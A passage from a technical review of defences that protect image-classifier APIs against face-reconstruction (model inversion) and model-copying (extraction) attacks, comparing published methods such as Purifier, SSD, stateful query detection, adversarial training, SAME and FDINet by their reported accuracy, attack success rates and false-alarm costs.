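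Suppose the logits for Alice, Bob and Carol are 2, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Two steps of 0.4 that lower Alice's logit and raise the others give 1.2, 1.8 and 0.8, which puts Bob ahead. The correction raises Alice's logit to 1.8, level with Bob's, and the API returns 42%, 42% and 16%. The label is unchanged as long as ties go to Alice, but a customer who would have seen a fairly clear identification now sees Alice and Bob as equally likely.

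On FaceScrub, the classifier's accuracy stayed at 81.5% while reconstruction error rose almost twentyfold, from 0.0126 to 0.2453. Wen and colleagues report a score distortion of 2.24, which they call minor. Two lists of probabilities can't differ by more than 2 in total, so this figure probably measures the change in the logits, not in the percentages a customer sees.

Most of the protection disappeared when the attacker knew about the defence and trained the inversion model to withstand it. Reconstruction error was then 0.0271, only about twice the undefended figure. Training the provider's own inversion model in the same way brought the error back up to 0.1657, but Wen and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapted again.

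### Purifying the scores

Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, include an attacker in the defence's training from the start. Their purifier G is a small network that receives the target model's scores F(x) and returns a cleaned version. It learns from photographs that the target was not trained on, and its basic loss has two parts:

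L(G) = E [ R(G(F(x)), F(x)) + λ · CE(G(F(x)), top label of F(x)) ]

The first part keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is a cross-entropy penalty, which grows as the purified scores give less probability to the original top label. It discourages label changes but does not rule them out. The purifier then trains against an inversion model H:

min_G max_H E [ L(G) − α · R(x, H(G(F(x)))) ]

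H learns to rebuild the photograph from the purified scores, and G learns to make H fail. This resembles adversarial training, but the target model stays fixed. The purified scores for different photographs cluster more tightly, so they reveal less about any one photograph. Yang and colleagues report up to four times the reconstruction error, with less than 0.4% loss in accuracy.

Yang and several of the same colleagues later built a successor, *Purifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), mainly to defend against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn whether a given record was in the training data. Purifier adds random noise inside the cleaning network. It also swaps the top two labels for some of the training photographs, so that the model no longer does better on those than on new ones. For the FaceScrub model, which labelled every training photograph correctly but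 only 77.7% of new ones, the formula implies swapping labels for about 22% of the training set. New photographs are almost unaffected, and test accuracy fell only from 77.68% to 77.52%.

With Purifier, reconstruction error on FaceScrub rose from 0.0114 to 0.0454, even though the attacker had trained a new inversion model on the purified scores. Returning only labels gave an error of 0.0420. By this measure, Purifier lets a provider keep returning scores while revealing about as little as labels would, but each prediction took 18 times as long.

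Pixel error may exaggerate Purifier's benefit. Reconstruction error was four times as high with Purifier as with MemGuard, a defence against membership inference that left the error almost unchanged at 0.0117. The faces differed much less in how recognisable they were. Microsoft's face-recognition service gave the reconstructions an average similarity to the originals of 0.14 with Purifier and 0.17 with MemGuard.

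The size of the accuracy loss is also less certain than the original papers suggest. When Wen and colleagues rebuilt the 2020 purifier, it cut accuracy on FaceScrub from 81.5% to 69.7%. Another team's version of Purifier cut accuracy on CelebA from 92.1% to 84.5%. Both teams had to guess some settings that the original papers left out, so poor tuning may explain part of the loss, but a provider would have to guess those settings too.

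### Pulling answers towards a class average

That second team was Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Shield Defense*, who address attacks that search for a chosen person's face. Purifier's developers had explicitly left such attacks out. The new method, SSD for short, tries to reduce a quantity called conditional mutual information:

I(X; Ŷ | Y) = I(X; Ŷ) − I(Ŷ; Y)

X is the input, Y its true class and Ŷ the predicted class. The left-hand side measures how much the prediction depends on the particular photograph once the person's identity is known. If it were zero, all photographs of Alice would get the same scores, and an attacker could not use the scores to tell a better likeness from a worse one. Accuracy need not suffer much, because reducing the right-hand side as a whole favours predictions that depend on the true class.

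For each query, the provider does the following:

1. It computes the scores f(x) and draws one class y at random, strongly favouring classes with high scores.
2. It looks up q_y, the average list of scores for photographs of that class, which it has calculated in advance.
3. It returns the list p that is as close as possible to q_y, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, subject to ‖p − f(x)‖₁ ≤ ε · H. Here H is the entropy of the original scores, which is high when the model is unsure.

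Suppose the scores for Alice, Bob and Carol are 60%, 30% and 10%. With Zhuang and colleagues' settings for one of their FaceScrub models, the draw picks Alice about 95% of the time. If photographs of Alice average 90%, 5% and 5%, the API then returns 82%, 9% and 9%. The draw picks Bob about one time in twenty. With a similar average for him, the API returns 38%, 52% and 10%, so the customer gets the wrong label. When the model is confident, the answer hardly changes, because the limit is tight and the draw is very unlikely to pick another class.

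SSD therefore does not guarantee that the top label stays the same. It limits the distortion and is unlikely to change the label of a clear photograph. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 5 percentage points with SSD. Each cell in the table gives the figure without SSD, then with it. The Mirror and C2FMI attacks use scores, while BREP and LOKT use only labels.

| Network and data | Test accuracy | Mirror | C2FMI | BREP | LOKT |
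|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-152, CelebA | 92.1% → 87.1% | 18.0% → 3.2% | 5.8% → 1.2% | 26.8% → 1.8% | 50.2% → 1.2% |
| IR-152, FaceScrub | 98.2% → 97.0% | 55.2% → 32.2% | 19.6% → 1.6% | 50.6% → 9.2% | 90.2% → 15.8% |
| VGG-16, FaceScrub | 91.8% → 89.3% | 29.0% → 16.4% | 12.8% → 3.2% | 28.2% → 10.8% | 75.8% → 24.0% |

Each attack accuracy is measured on 500 reconstructions of 100 people. With SSD on, the reconstructions were also further from the real faces according to a separate face-recognition network, so the improvement doesn't depend only on the classifier that scored them. SSD protects less well in some cases. Mirror still succeeded in almost a third of its attempts against the larger FaceScrub network, and the accuracy of RLBMI, an attack based on reinforcement learning, fell only from 44% to 21% on CelebA.

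SSD adds only 2.5% to 7.4% to computing time. Its random draw may be a weakness, because repeated answers to the same query could reveal information about the original scores. Zhuang and colleagues suggest deriving the draw from the query, so that the same photograph always gets the same answer. They did not test SSD against an attacker who had adapted to it.

### What remains when the API returns only labels

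A label-only API gives an inversion model very little information. A label chosen from 530 people carries at most about nine bits, so the model can produce a typical face for that person but can't tell which photograph the customer sent. On simple data, a typical image may be all an attacker needs. When Wen and colleagues tested handwritten digits, the inversion model still drew clear zeros and sevens from heavily altered scores.

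Withholding scores does much less against a search for a chosen person. LOKT uses the labels to train substitute models and then inverts those. It reached 90.2% on the undefended FaceScrub network, while Mirror reached 55.2% with full scores. The attacks differ in design; labels don't contain more information than scores, and an attacker who receives scores can ignore them and run LOKT.

A defence that never changes the top label can't weaken an attack that uses only labels. Wen and colleagues' method therefore can't stop such an attack, however much noise it adds to the scores. Purifier, which rarely changes the label of a new image, has nearly the same limitation. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests on CelebA, it cut Mirror from 18.0% to 3.6% but LOKT only from 50.2% to 40.2%.

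SSD probably works against label-only attacks because it sometimes returns the wrong label. Models often have low confidence when classifying an attacker's generated faces, which is when SSD is most likely to change the label. Honest customers can also get wrong labels when their photographs are unclear. At similar model accuracy on CelebA, though, the LOKT attack's success rate was 1.2% against SSD, compared with 32.4% against MID and 30.8% against BiDO, which are both training-time defences.

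### Recognising a search from its queries

Instead of altering every customer's answers, a provider could try to notice the search and stop it. The best-developed method for this comes from work on adversarial examples. An attacker without access to the gradients finds an adversarial example by sending many slightly different versions of one picture. In Chen, Carlini and Wagner, in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, the detector looks for these runs of similar pictures in four steps:

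1. **Encode the query.** A neural network turns each picture into 256 numbers. It has learned to give similar numbers to a picture and to rotated, cropped or brightened copies of it, and different numbers to unrelated pictures.
2. **Compare it with stored queries.** The detector finds the 50 nearest encodings among the account's earlier queries and averages their distances from the new one.
3. **Flag the account if the average is too small.** The threshold is set so that 0.1% of the training pictures would raise an alarm if someone sent them all in random order.
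4. **Respond.** The provider closes the account, either at once or after a delay that makes it harder to tell which query raised the alarm.

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 against two standard attacks. One needed an average of 325,200 queries to find an adversarial example and raised 6,377 alarms, while the other needed 14,720 queries and raised 288. Both raised one alarm for every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible because the detector needs 50 stored queries for comparison. An attacker who had to open a new account after each alarm would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one adversarial example.

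Adaptive attackers did better but were still detected. The most effective adapted attack succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 alarms on average. A simpler detector that compared raw pixels instead of encodings raised only 12 alarms against the same attack. At the prices Chen and colleagues quote, storing a customer's last 10,000 encodings costs less than a tenth of a cent per month.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag about 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, and the service closes an account after a single flag. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. The honest traffic in their tests also consisted of unrelated pictures, whereas real customers may send video frames or several shots of the same object.

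The detector can't catch attacks that the attacker prepares offline on a substitute model, so Chen and colleagues recommend combining it with a form of adversarial training. In their tests, this cut the success rate of the strongest such attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, while the classifier's error rate rose from 7.8% to 14.6%. The combination could be counterproductive for a provider worried about inversion, because adversarial training probably makes faces easier to reconstruct.

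### Would it detect inversion?

There is little direct evidence on whether query detection stops inversion. Li and colleagues say that a cloud provider could easily detect large numbers of similar requests and interrupt an inversion attack, but they don't test this. Chen and colleagues tested detection only on searches for adversarial examples. *MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for inversion research, implements seven defences, none of which detects queries. Five change the training, and two, Purifier and SSD, alter the answers. The 2024 survey of inversion likewise divides defences for image models into those applied during training and those that alter answers.

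How many chances a detector would have depends on the number of queries. Li and colleagues compare the budgets of three attacks that use scores:

| Attack | 1 person | 10 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBMI | 80,000 | 800,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Mirror | 120,000 | 300,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Li and colleagues | 3,500 | 12,500 | 52,500 |

Shou gives 40,000 for RLBMI, perhaps because that figure counts training episodes, each of which can involve two queries. Li and colleagues quote a price of $0.001 per call for commercial face recognition. At that price, attacking 50 people would cost $4,000 with RLBMI and about $53 with their method. Their method was also at least as accurate in one test, reaching 44% attack accuracy on an undefended network trained on VGGFace2, compared with 43% for RLBMI and 24% for Mirror.

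A provider could detect a long search from its own answers as well as from the queries' drift towards one face. A detector could look for accounts in which one person's score starts low and climbs over hundreds of queries, a pattern that an honest customer has little reason to produce. If inversion queries were as similar to each other as those in Chen and colleagues' unadapted attacks, an 80,000-query search would raise more than 1,500 alarms.

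Queries in an inversion search may well be less similar to one another than queries in a search for an adversarial example. An adversarial example has to stay very close to the original picture, so the attacker must use tiny changes. An inversion search moves between faces that a generator can produce, and two successive candidates may differ in hair, pose or lighting. Chen and colleagues' encoder learned to recognise altered copies of one picture, not different pictures of similar people. A provider could use an encoder that recognises identity instead, but that would make a door-entry system look suspicious for sending the same employees' faces every morning.

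Attacks with smaller query budgets are also harder to detect. Li and colleagues' attack does most of its searching on a substitute model, so only about 1,000 search queries per person reach the API. At one alarm per 51 queries, these would raise at most 20 alarms. The search also starts from a face already close to the target, so the provider would see less of the gradual drift. To stop the attack before the search reaches the API, a detector would have to recognise the 2,500 queries that train the substitute. These queries amount to a small extraction attack, and they use varied, generated faces that do not converge on any one person.

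## Adversarial training and model extraction

An inversion attack that begins by copying the target leaves little time to detect it, so a provider might prefer a model that is hard to copy. Researchers have proposed adversarial training for this purpose, but they use the term for two different things.

Ordinary adversarial training, the min-max procedure described earlier, teaches the target model to keep its label when an input changes slightly. It does not take copying into account. Training against copying aims to make the model's answers less useful for training a substitute. Some versions are also called adversarial training because they use adversarial examples, but they don't necessarily make the model harder to fool.

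### Robust models may be easier to copy

*Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) compared the extraction of conventionally and adversarially trained models on three datasets of small images: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and MNIST (handwritten digits). It used the Knockoff Nets attack, which queries the target with unrelated natural images. These were general photographs for the CIFAR-10 and SVHN targets and pictures of clothes for the MNIST target. The API returned scores for every class, and the substitute model had a different architecture from the target.

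For SVHN they report one conventional target and eight adversarially trained ones, made with two standard methods at four strengths. Agreement between substitute and target was as follows:

| Target's training | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 57.5% | 72.0% | 84.8% |
| Adversarial, average of eight | 62.3% | 75.6% | 86.1% |
| Adversarial, lowest to highest | 59.7–65.8% | 72.6–78.7% | 84.6–87.4% |

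At 15,000 queries, all eight adversarially trained targets were easier to copy than the conventional one. At 50,000, the average gain in agreement was little more than one percentage point, and one of the eight was slightly harder to copy. An attacker can save more queries than these gaps suggest. The copy of the easiest target reached 78.7% agreement at 25,000 queries, while linear interpolation between the conventional target's results gives about 38,000 queries for the same level.

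Khaled and colleagues summarise their results as up to 1.2 times the accuracy and agreement with less than three quarters of the queries, but the largest ratio on SVHN at these three budgets is 1.14. They give one figure per target on SVHN, with no spread across repeated runs. Two of the eight targets have identical results to the second decimal at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which looks like a copying error.

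A bigger reservation is that Khaled and colleagues made adversarial images in advance, added them to the training set and retrained, whereas full adversarial training searches for new worst-case changes to the images at every training step. Their version seems mild, because the SVHN targets' accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly, from 96.1% to between 96.3% and 96.5%. Full adversarial training usually lowers this accuracy, as it did for Mejia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

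### Smoother boundaries as an explanation

The target is easier to copy, probably because adversarial training smooths its decision boundaries, the surfaces where its label changes. A model that must give the same label to everything within ε of a training image has less room for narrow pockets of another label nearby. A substitute is trained on scattered points and must interpolate between them, so it will miss narrow pockets but can follow a smooth boundary fairly well. Jagielski and colleagues' worst case for exact recovery relied on such a pocket.

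Khaled and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their results fit it only partly. A smoother target should help the attacker most when it has few points, and the gain is largest at 15,000 queries. Stronger adversarial training should also make the boundaries smoother and the model easier to copy, but on SVHN at the two smaller budgets, agreement rose with strength up to ε = 0.10 and then fell at 0.15. Another possibility is that a model trained on distorted images gives more informative scores for unfamiliar pictures, such as the photographs this attacker sent to a house-number classifier.

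### The opposite result

*A Comprehensive Defense Framework Against Model Extraction Attacks* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) recommends ordinary adversarial training as the first layer of a defence called AMAO. It assumes that attackers make small changes to seed inputs, and such attackers learn most from queries close to a boundary between classes. Suppose a picture of a shirt lies 0.05 from the boundary with "coat". An attacker who changes it by 0.1 in the right direction gets "shirt" for the original and "coat" for the changed version, and learns that the boundary runs between them. If adversarial training has moved the boundary 0.15 away, the same change returns "shirt" both times and the attacker learns much less.

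Both arguments could be right. A smooth boundary may be easier to learn from scattered pictures but harder to locate with small steps, especially when the API returns only labels. But the results don't split cleanly by type of attack. Jiang and colleagues tested Knockoff Nets and two attacks that modify seeds. They report that substitutes of adversarially trained targets were always less accurate, and that the effect was bigger when the API returned only labels. Their Knockoff Nets result directly contradicts that of Khaled and colleagues.

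*RADEP* (Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues, 2025) makes a more recent comparison, using the same four data sets and network designs as Jiang and colleagues. These are the substitute's accuracies under one of the seed-modifying attacks, first for a conventional target and then for an adversarially trained one. ImageNette is a small subset of the ImageNet photographs.

| Data | API returns labels only | API returns scores |
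|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.2% → 88.9% | 95.6% → 91.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.3% → 77.9% | 81.4% → 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.8% → 42.1% | 44.0% → 43.1% |
| ImageNette | 51.3% → 47.2% | 55.8% → 54.9% |

Chakraborty and colleagues describe the substitutes of adversarially trained targets as consistently less accurate, although the Fashion-MNIST substitute improved when the API returned scores. On average, accuracy fell by about two points when the API returned labels and one point when it returned scores.

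Drops this small may not mean that copying became harder. If adversarial training makes the target two points less accurate, a perfect copy will also be two points less accurate. Jiang and colleagues report that their whole defence reduces accuracy by under 3%, and attribute a small part of that loss to adversarial training. Measuring how often the copy and target agree would distinguish a worse copy from a worse target, but both teams omit the agreement figures and say that they follow the same trend as accuracy.

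Both teams also argue that adversarial training forces the attacker to send more queries, which would give a detector more queries to analyse. But they fixed the number of queries for each attack and data set, so these comparisons don't measure whether the attacker needs more. Khaled and colleagues varied the number and found that the attacker needed fewer queries with adversarial training.

On this evidence, a provider shouldn't adopt ordinary adversarial training as a defence against extraction. The measured effects are small and go in both directions, and in the only comparison that includes agreement, adversarial training made copying easier. All three studies used image classifiers no larger than ResNet-34, a 34-layer network that is small by current standards, so they provide weak evidence about large models and no direct evidence about language models.

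### Whether the copy is robust too

A robust model takes more data and computation to train, so an attacker may want to copy its robustness as well as its accuracy. *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much robustness carries over to the copy. The target was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the full min-max procedure. The attacker had 5,000 images of the same kind, a network pretrained on other public images, and only labels from the API. The paper measures robust accuracy at the usual ε of 0.031, using a strong combination of attacks aimed at each model in turn.

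| Model | Clean accuracy | Agreement with target | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 82.9% | – | 47.9% |
| Copy made with ordinary pictures | 74.1% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Copy made with modified seeds | 64.0% | 71.4% | 12.1% |
| Copy made with "uncertain examples" | 71.5% | 82.3% | 29.1% |

Copies made by querying the target with ordinary images had much of its accuracy but almost none of its robustness. The last row shows the team's own attack, which queries the target with inputs that the substitute rates about equally likely to belong to any class. This attack recovered roughly three fifths of the target's robust accuracy. The two copies with about 82% agreement are almost indistinguishable on ordinary test images, yet one is fifteen times as robust as the other, so agreement on ordinary images is a poor guide to whether an attacker has copied the target's robustness.

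Copying robustness took many queries. The best results needed about half a million, sent in 100 rounds of 5,000, and stopping at 80 rounds lowered robust accuracy from 29.2% to 26.4%. Robust accuracy also depended on the attacker's data. It was only 15.1% when the attacker used pictures of house numbers instead of suitable pictures, while adding 5,000 pictures from a similar collection raised it to 33.5%. These figures come from one attack in 2023 and shouldn't be read as an upper limit.

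When Li, Xu and colleagues used the same attack on a conventionally trained target, the copy was not robust, which is good evidence that the robustness came from the target's answers and not from the unusual queries. An attacker can also make a substitute robust without relying on the target's robustness, by labelling 5,000 pictures through the API and training the substitute adversarially. This substitute scored 30.4% on a somewhat weaker robustness test, compared with 29.9% for the team's own attack, but its clean accuracy was about eight points lower.

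Khaled and colleagues concluded instead that copies of robust targets are as robust as the targets themselves, even when the attacker sends only natural images. The results probably differ because the copies were tested differently. Khaled and colleagues explain that adversarial images made to fool the target are less effective against the copy, which suggests that they did not make new ones for each copy. A model can resist attacks designed for another model and still fail against attacks designed for it, so the near-zero figure from the direct test is more convincing.

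### Training against synthetic queries

Training against copying is judged differently, by whether honest customers get good answers and a substitute model trained on those answers performs badly. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training*, address attackers who have no data and train a generator to invent queries. They object that earlier defences use too much computation, assume too much about the attacker's queries, or only delay theft or prove it afterwards.

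Their method, MeCo, builds on distributionally robust training. In its general form, this solves:

min_θ max_{Q ∈ U(P)} E_{(x,y)∼Q} [ L(θ, x, y) ]

P is the distribution of the training data, and U(P) is a set of distributions close to it. In ordinary adversarial training, the inner step finds the worst small change to each image separately. Here the inner step finds the worst shift in the data as a whole, and the outer step keeps the model accurate despite that shift. Wang and Luan say MeCo's version uses a generator that adapts its perturbations to the input.

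The outer step trains the model to tolerate such perturbations on genuine data, but does not train it to do so on an attacker's synthetic inputs. Perturbations that vary with the input should also make the attacker's generator harder to improve, because they make the necessary comparisons between similar inputs less reliable.

A later method explicitly separates real from invented inputs. *Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction* (Wang, 2024) perturbs the model's weights during training, with perturbations that are as large as possible on simulated out-of-distribution inputs, to make theft harder, and as small as possible on the real training data, to preserve accuracy. The paper reports that substitute models are much less accurate as a result, whether the API returns scores or only labels.

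An older approach, the Ensemble of Diverse Models, trains several models to disagree on out-of-distribution inputs. Zhao and colleagues explain that this creates discontinuities that hinder extraction. If the smoothness explanation is right, ordinary adversarial training does roughly the reverse, because it removes abrupt changes that a substitute model would struggle to learn. This is the clearest reason not to treat evidence about one kind of training as evidence about the other.

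Defences that degrade answers to unfamiliar inputs depend on the attacker sending such inputs. An attacker with real images of the kind the model classifies, as in Jagielski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, would mostly get normal answers, while an honest customer with unusual data might get degraded ones.

### Training the scores to mislead

Yilmaz and Keles (2024), in *Adversarial Sparse Teacher*, target attackers who train the substitute on full scores. This is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Full scores give the student more information than the label alone because they also show how the teacher scored the wrong answers. For example, a picture of a cat might score a little for "dog" and almost nothing for "truck".

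The method trains the teacher to give misleading patterns. Adversarial examples supply them, because a picture altered to fool the model produces high scores for wrong classes. A thesis on this approach, *Defending Against Distillation-Based Model Stealing Attacks*, describes the step as mixing sparse outputs from adversarial images with the original ones, where "sparse" means that only a few classes keep distinctive scores. The training has two aims:

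- the original top class stays slightly ahead, so that the label remains correct;
- the scores as a whole have higher entropy, meaning that they are more evenly spread.

Suppose an ordinary model scores a picture 90% cat, 8% dog, 1% truck and 1% ship. A model trained in this way might return 35% cat, 10% dog, 30% truck and 25% ship. The label is still "cat", but the entropy has risen from 0.56 to 1.88 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four classes. A student model trained on these scores will learn to treat cats as similar to trucks. The defended model therefore learns to reproduce some of the effects of an adversarial change, rather than to resist the change as it would in ordinary adversarial training.

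Accuracy figures don't fully measure the harm this does to honest customers, because the top label can be right every time while the scores are useless as measures of confidence. Customers who rely on the scores for that purpose are affected on every query, whether or not anyone is trying to copy the model.

An attacker can ignore the scores and use the labels, as with the inversion defences that alter only the scores. At best, the method limits an informed attacker to what a label-only API would reveal. That can still be worthwhile where scores greatly speed up extraction, but a provider could get the same protection by withholding them.

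*Undistillable* (2021) introduced an earlier method of this type, the "Nasty Teacher", a network trained to perform almost normally while making any student that learns from it perform poorly. *Distilling the Undistillable* (2022) showed with two techniques that a student could still learn from a Nasty Teacher, and outlined a stronger version of the defence. This result is a reason to discount tests in which the attacker uses the scores as returned, though it doesn't show that the Adversarial Sparse Teacher fails too.

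*ADS-C* (2026), which proposes a rival defence applied when the model answers, points out that training-time defences also require retraining and access to the original data, which is often infeasible for a large deployed model. A provider that discovers a weakness in one of these defences may have to retrain the model again to fix it.

### What the favourable verdict refers to

Zhao and colleagues write in their 2025 survey that adversarial training can make extraction substantially more difficult and costly while keeping performance high for legitimate users, though it adds computation and needs careful tuning. This seems to conflict with the finding that adversarially trained models are easier to copy.

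Most of the conflict arises because "adversarial training" is used for different methods. The survey introduces the subject with the formula for ordinary adversarial training, but none of its three examples uses that formula to protect the target. The Adversarial Sparse Teacher trains the target to give misleading scores, SEAT adversarially trains a query detector instead of the target, and DAS-AST adjusts the model's outputs when it detects an extraction attempt. The survey's praise therefore applies to training against copying and to methods that detect or respond to an attack, while Khaled and colleagues' warning applies to ordinary adversarial training. The evidence in favour of ordinary adversarial training is the small and disputed effect reported by Jiang and colleagues and by Chakraborty and colleagues. A provider that followed the survey's formula instead of its examples would get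 a model that is harder to fool but might be easier to copy.

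## Judging each query by its content

Ordinary adversarial training gives little reliable protection against model extraction, so a provider may do better to look for signs of it in the queries. The simplest detectors judge each query alone, by how much it differs from the training data. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, observed that all existing attacks sent out-of-distribution queries, because an attacker without the private training data has to use other data. Such a detector doesn't need to record who sent each query, so splitting queries among many accounts doesn't help an attacker evade it.

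The target model is often less confident about unfamiliar inputs, so a provider could use the scores the model already produces as a rough test, flagging any query whose top score falls below a threshold. But networks can also be very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues tried this test on a classifier of retina scans, with a threshold that flagged 5% of honest scans. It also flagged only 5% of unrelated photographs, no better than flagging queries at random.

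### A separate classifier for unfamiliar images

Atli and colleagues therefore built a second classifier to filter queries before they reach the target model. The provider sets it up as follows:

1. It labels its own training images 0 and adds 90,000 photographs labelled 1. These come from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.
2. It passes every image through ResNet-101, a network already trained on ImageNet, and keeps the features that the network computes just before its final layer.
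3. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the 0 or 1 from those features.

The provider needs its training images and a labelled set of outliers, but not query history or access to the target's parameters. Fitting takes minutes on an ordinary processor because ResNet-101 stays unchanged.

The test used five target models and the Knockoff Nets attack. Honest customers sent images from each target's test set, and the attacker sent 10,000 ImageNet photographs that the detector had not seen. The last column of the table gives the best result from three standard scores that are computed from the target model and need no outlier images.

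| Target's task | Attack queries flagged | Honest queries flagged | Attack queries flagged by the best standard score, with 5% of honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina scans | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 4% | 91% |
| Bird species | 93% | 7% | 43% |
| Caltech (256 kinds of object) | 63% | 44% | 13% |

Detection gets worse the more the target's training data resemble the attacker's photographs. ImageNet shares no classes with the retina scans and contains only 1% of the bird classes, but it contains 42% of the Caltech classes. Atli and colleagues also left such shared classes out of the detector's examples of normal images, which may explain some of the false alarms on Caltech. They consider the Caltech detector unfit for use.

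The results were almost the same when the attacker sent photographs from OpenImages, a different collection, so the detector had not just memorised ImageNet. But both collections consist of everyday photographs, and the test did not include synthetic images or modified seeds.

Even with the detectors in the better rows, a provider that acted on every flag would act against many honest queries. Suppose a bird classifier receives 10,000 queries, 100 of them from an attacker. The detector flags 93 of the attacker's queries and about 693 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about one flag in eight is correct.

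### Reconstructing the query

A detector trained on one set of outliers may miss others. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAME*, avoid outliers altogether by testing how well a network can reconstruct the query. Their method works in three steps:

1. **Reconstruct the image.** A masked autoencoder is a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. This one has learned only from the provider's training images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and others badly. It turns the query x into a reconstruction x̂.
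2. **Classify both versions.** The target model F classifies the original. An auxiliary model F_aux, which has learned to match the target's predictions from reconstructed images, classifies x̂.
3. **Combine the differences.** The score adds the reconstruction error to the shift in the prediction, with α setting the balance:

S(x) = α‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α)‖F(x) − F_aux(x̂)‖²

The second term is meant to catch modified seeds. A genuine image with small changes reconstructs about as well as the original, so the first term misses it. Suppose α is 0.5 and two pictures of shirts both have a reconstruction error of 0.04. For the unmodified picture, the target gives 90% shirt and 10% coat, and the auxiliary model gives 88% and 12%. The score is 0.02. An attacker has changed the other picture so that the target gives 40% shirt and 60% coat, but the auxiliary model still gives 85% and 15% for the reconstruction.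 This picture's score is 0.22, about eleven times as high.

The provider needs its training data and the target's predictions, but no outliers, query history or access to the target's parameters, and it doesn't have to retrain the target. In the CIFAR-10 test, the target kept an accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 80.8% and 80.4% under two rival defences that retrain it with outliers. One is outlier exposure, which trains the target to spread its scores evenly over the classes when given an outlier, and the other is the Ensemble of Diverse Models.

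Xie and colleagues tested one attack from each source of queries. The tests used 1,000 queries on MNIST and 6,000 on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many honest queries each detector flagged when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of attack queries.

| Source of attack queries | SAME, MNIST | SAME, CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure, CIFAR-10 | Ensemble, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified seeds | 27.4% | 56.7% | 64.4% | 71.4% |
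| Natural images | 1.3% | 44.0% | 60.8% | 72.5% |
| Synthetic images | 0.0% | 12.5% | 44.3% | 49.7% |

SAME beats both rivals in every CIFAR-10 comparison, but a provider still couldn't use it to block single queries on that dataset, because catching 95% of the natural attack images would mean flagging 44% of honest ones. Xie and colleagues suggest linking the score to a graded response, such as making suspicious customers do more computation before they get an answer. This would reduce the harm from errors but not their number.

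### Distances at several layers

Yao and colleagues look inside the target model. As an image passes through a network, each layer computes its own features, with early layers responding to simple patterns and later ones to whole objects. FDINet compares these features with those of typical training images:

1. For each class, the provider picks the training images that the target classifies most confidently. These are the anchors. The CIFAR-10 test used 100 per class and the other tests 20.
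2. When a query x arrives, the target assigns it a class c. At each of five layers l, FDINet measures the distance from the query's features to those of every anchor x_{c,j} in that class:

 I(l, j) = ‖Fˡ(x) − Fˡ(x_{c,j})‖₂

3. This gives 500 distances for a CIFAR-10 query and 100 for the others. A small neural network, trained on the provider's own images and an auxiliary set of outliers, takes the distances and labels the query normal or suspicious.
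4. FDINet pools the labels of 50 queries from the same customer and raises an alarm if the share of suspicious ones exceeds a threshold.

FDINet requires the provider's training data, an auxiliary dataset and the target model's internal features. It doesn't compare a query with earlier ones, but the provider has to keep a running count for each account.

Pooling makes a large difference because the decisions on single queries are poor. On CIFAR-10, FDINet labelled as many as 34.6% of honest queries suspicious, or about 17 in a batch of 50. The threshold is 0.47, so an alarm requires 24 flagged queries. If the errors were independent, about 3.5% of honest batches would reach 24, which is consistent with the measured false positive rates of 1.7% to 4.1%. *Model-Guardian* (2025), a newer detector that examines gradients instead of distances, also pools its decisions and stops answering a user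 once the share of flagged queries passes a limit.

Yao and colleagues ran two attacks for each source of queries. These are the shares of 50-query batches that FDINet flagged:

| Target's task | Modified seeds | Natural images | Synthetic images | Honest batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90–93% | 80–82% | 98–100% | 1.7–4.1% |
| Traffic signs | 90% | 96–100% | 100% | 0% |
| Faces | 97% | 84–97% | 100% | 0–0.3% |
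| Skin cancer | 93% | 89–90% | 97–100% | 0% |

With batches of 500 queries, detection of natural images on CIFAR-10 rose to 90–92% and the false alarms disappeared, but each test of 50,000 queries contained only 100 batches.

The results for natural images are less general than they look. In three of the four tasks, the auxiliary images that trained the detector were different pictures from the attacker's but came from the same collection, even though Yao and colleagues say that the defender knows nothing about how the attacker chooses queries. Only the face test used different collections, and the detector still scored 84% to 97%. The results for synthetic images and modified seeds are better evidence that FDINet generalises, because the auxiliary sets contained neither. Some of the detected attacks also posed little threat. On traffic signs, five of the six copies had the right answer among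 their top three predictions at most 40% of the time.

FDINet did worse against an attacker who knew how it worked and adjusted the queries' features to look normal. On CIFAR-10, detection of natural images fell from about 80% to 32–64%, which Yao and colleagues call a slight decrease. On skin cancer, it fell from about 90% to 56–80%. Detection of synthetic images and modified seeds hardly changed. Another attacker evaded detection entirely by hiding the attack among harmless queries, but had to send 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries in total.

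### Comparing accounts for collusion

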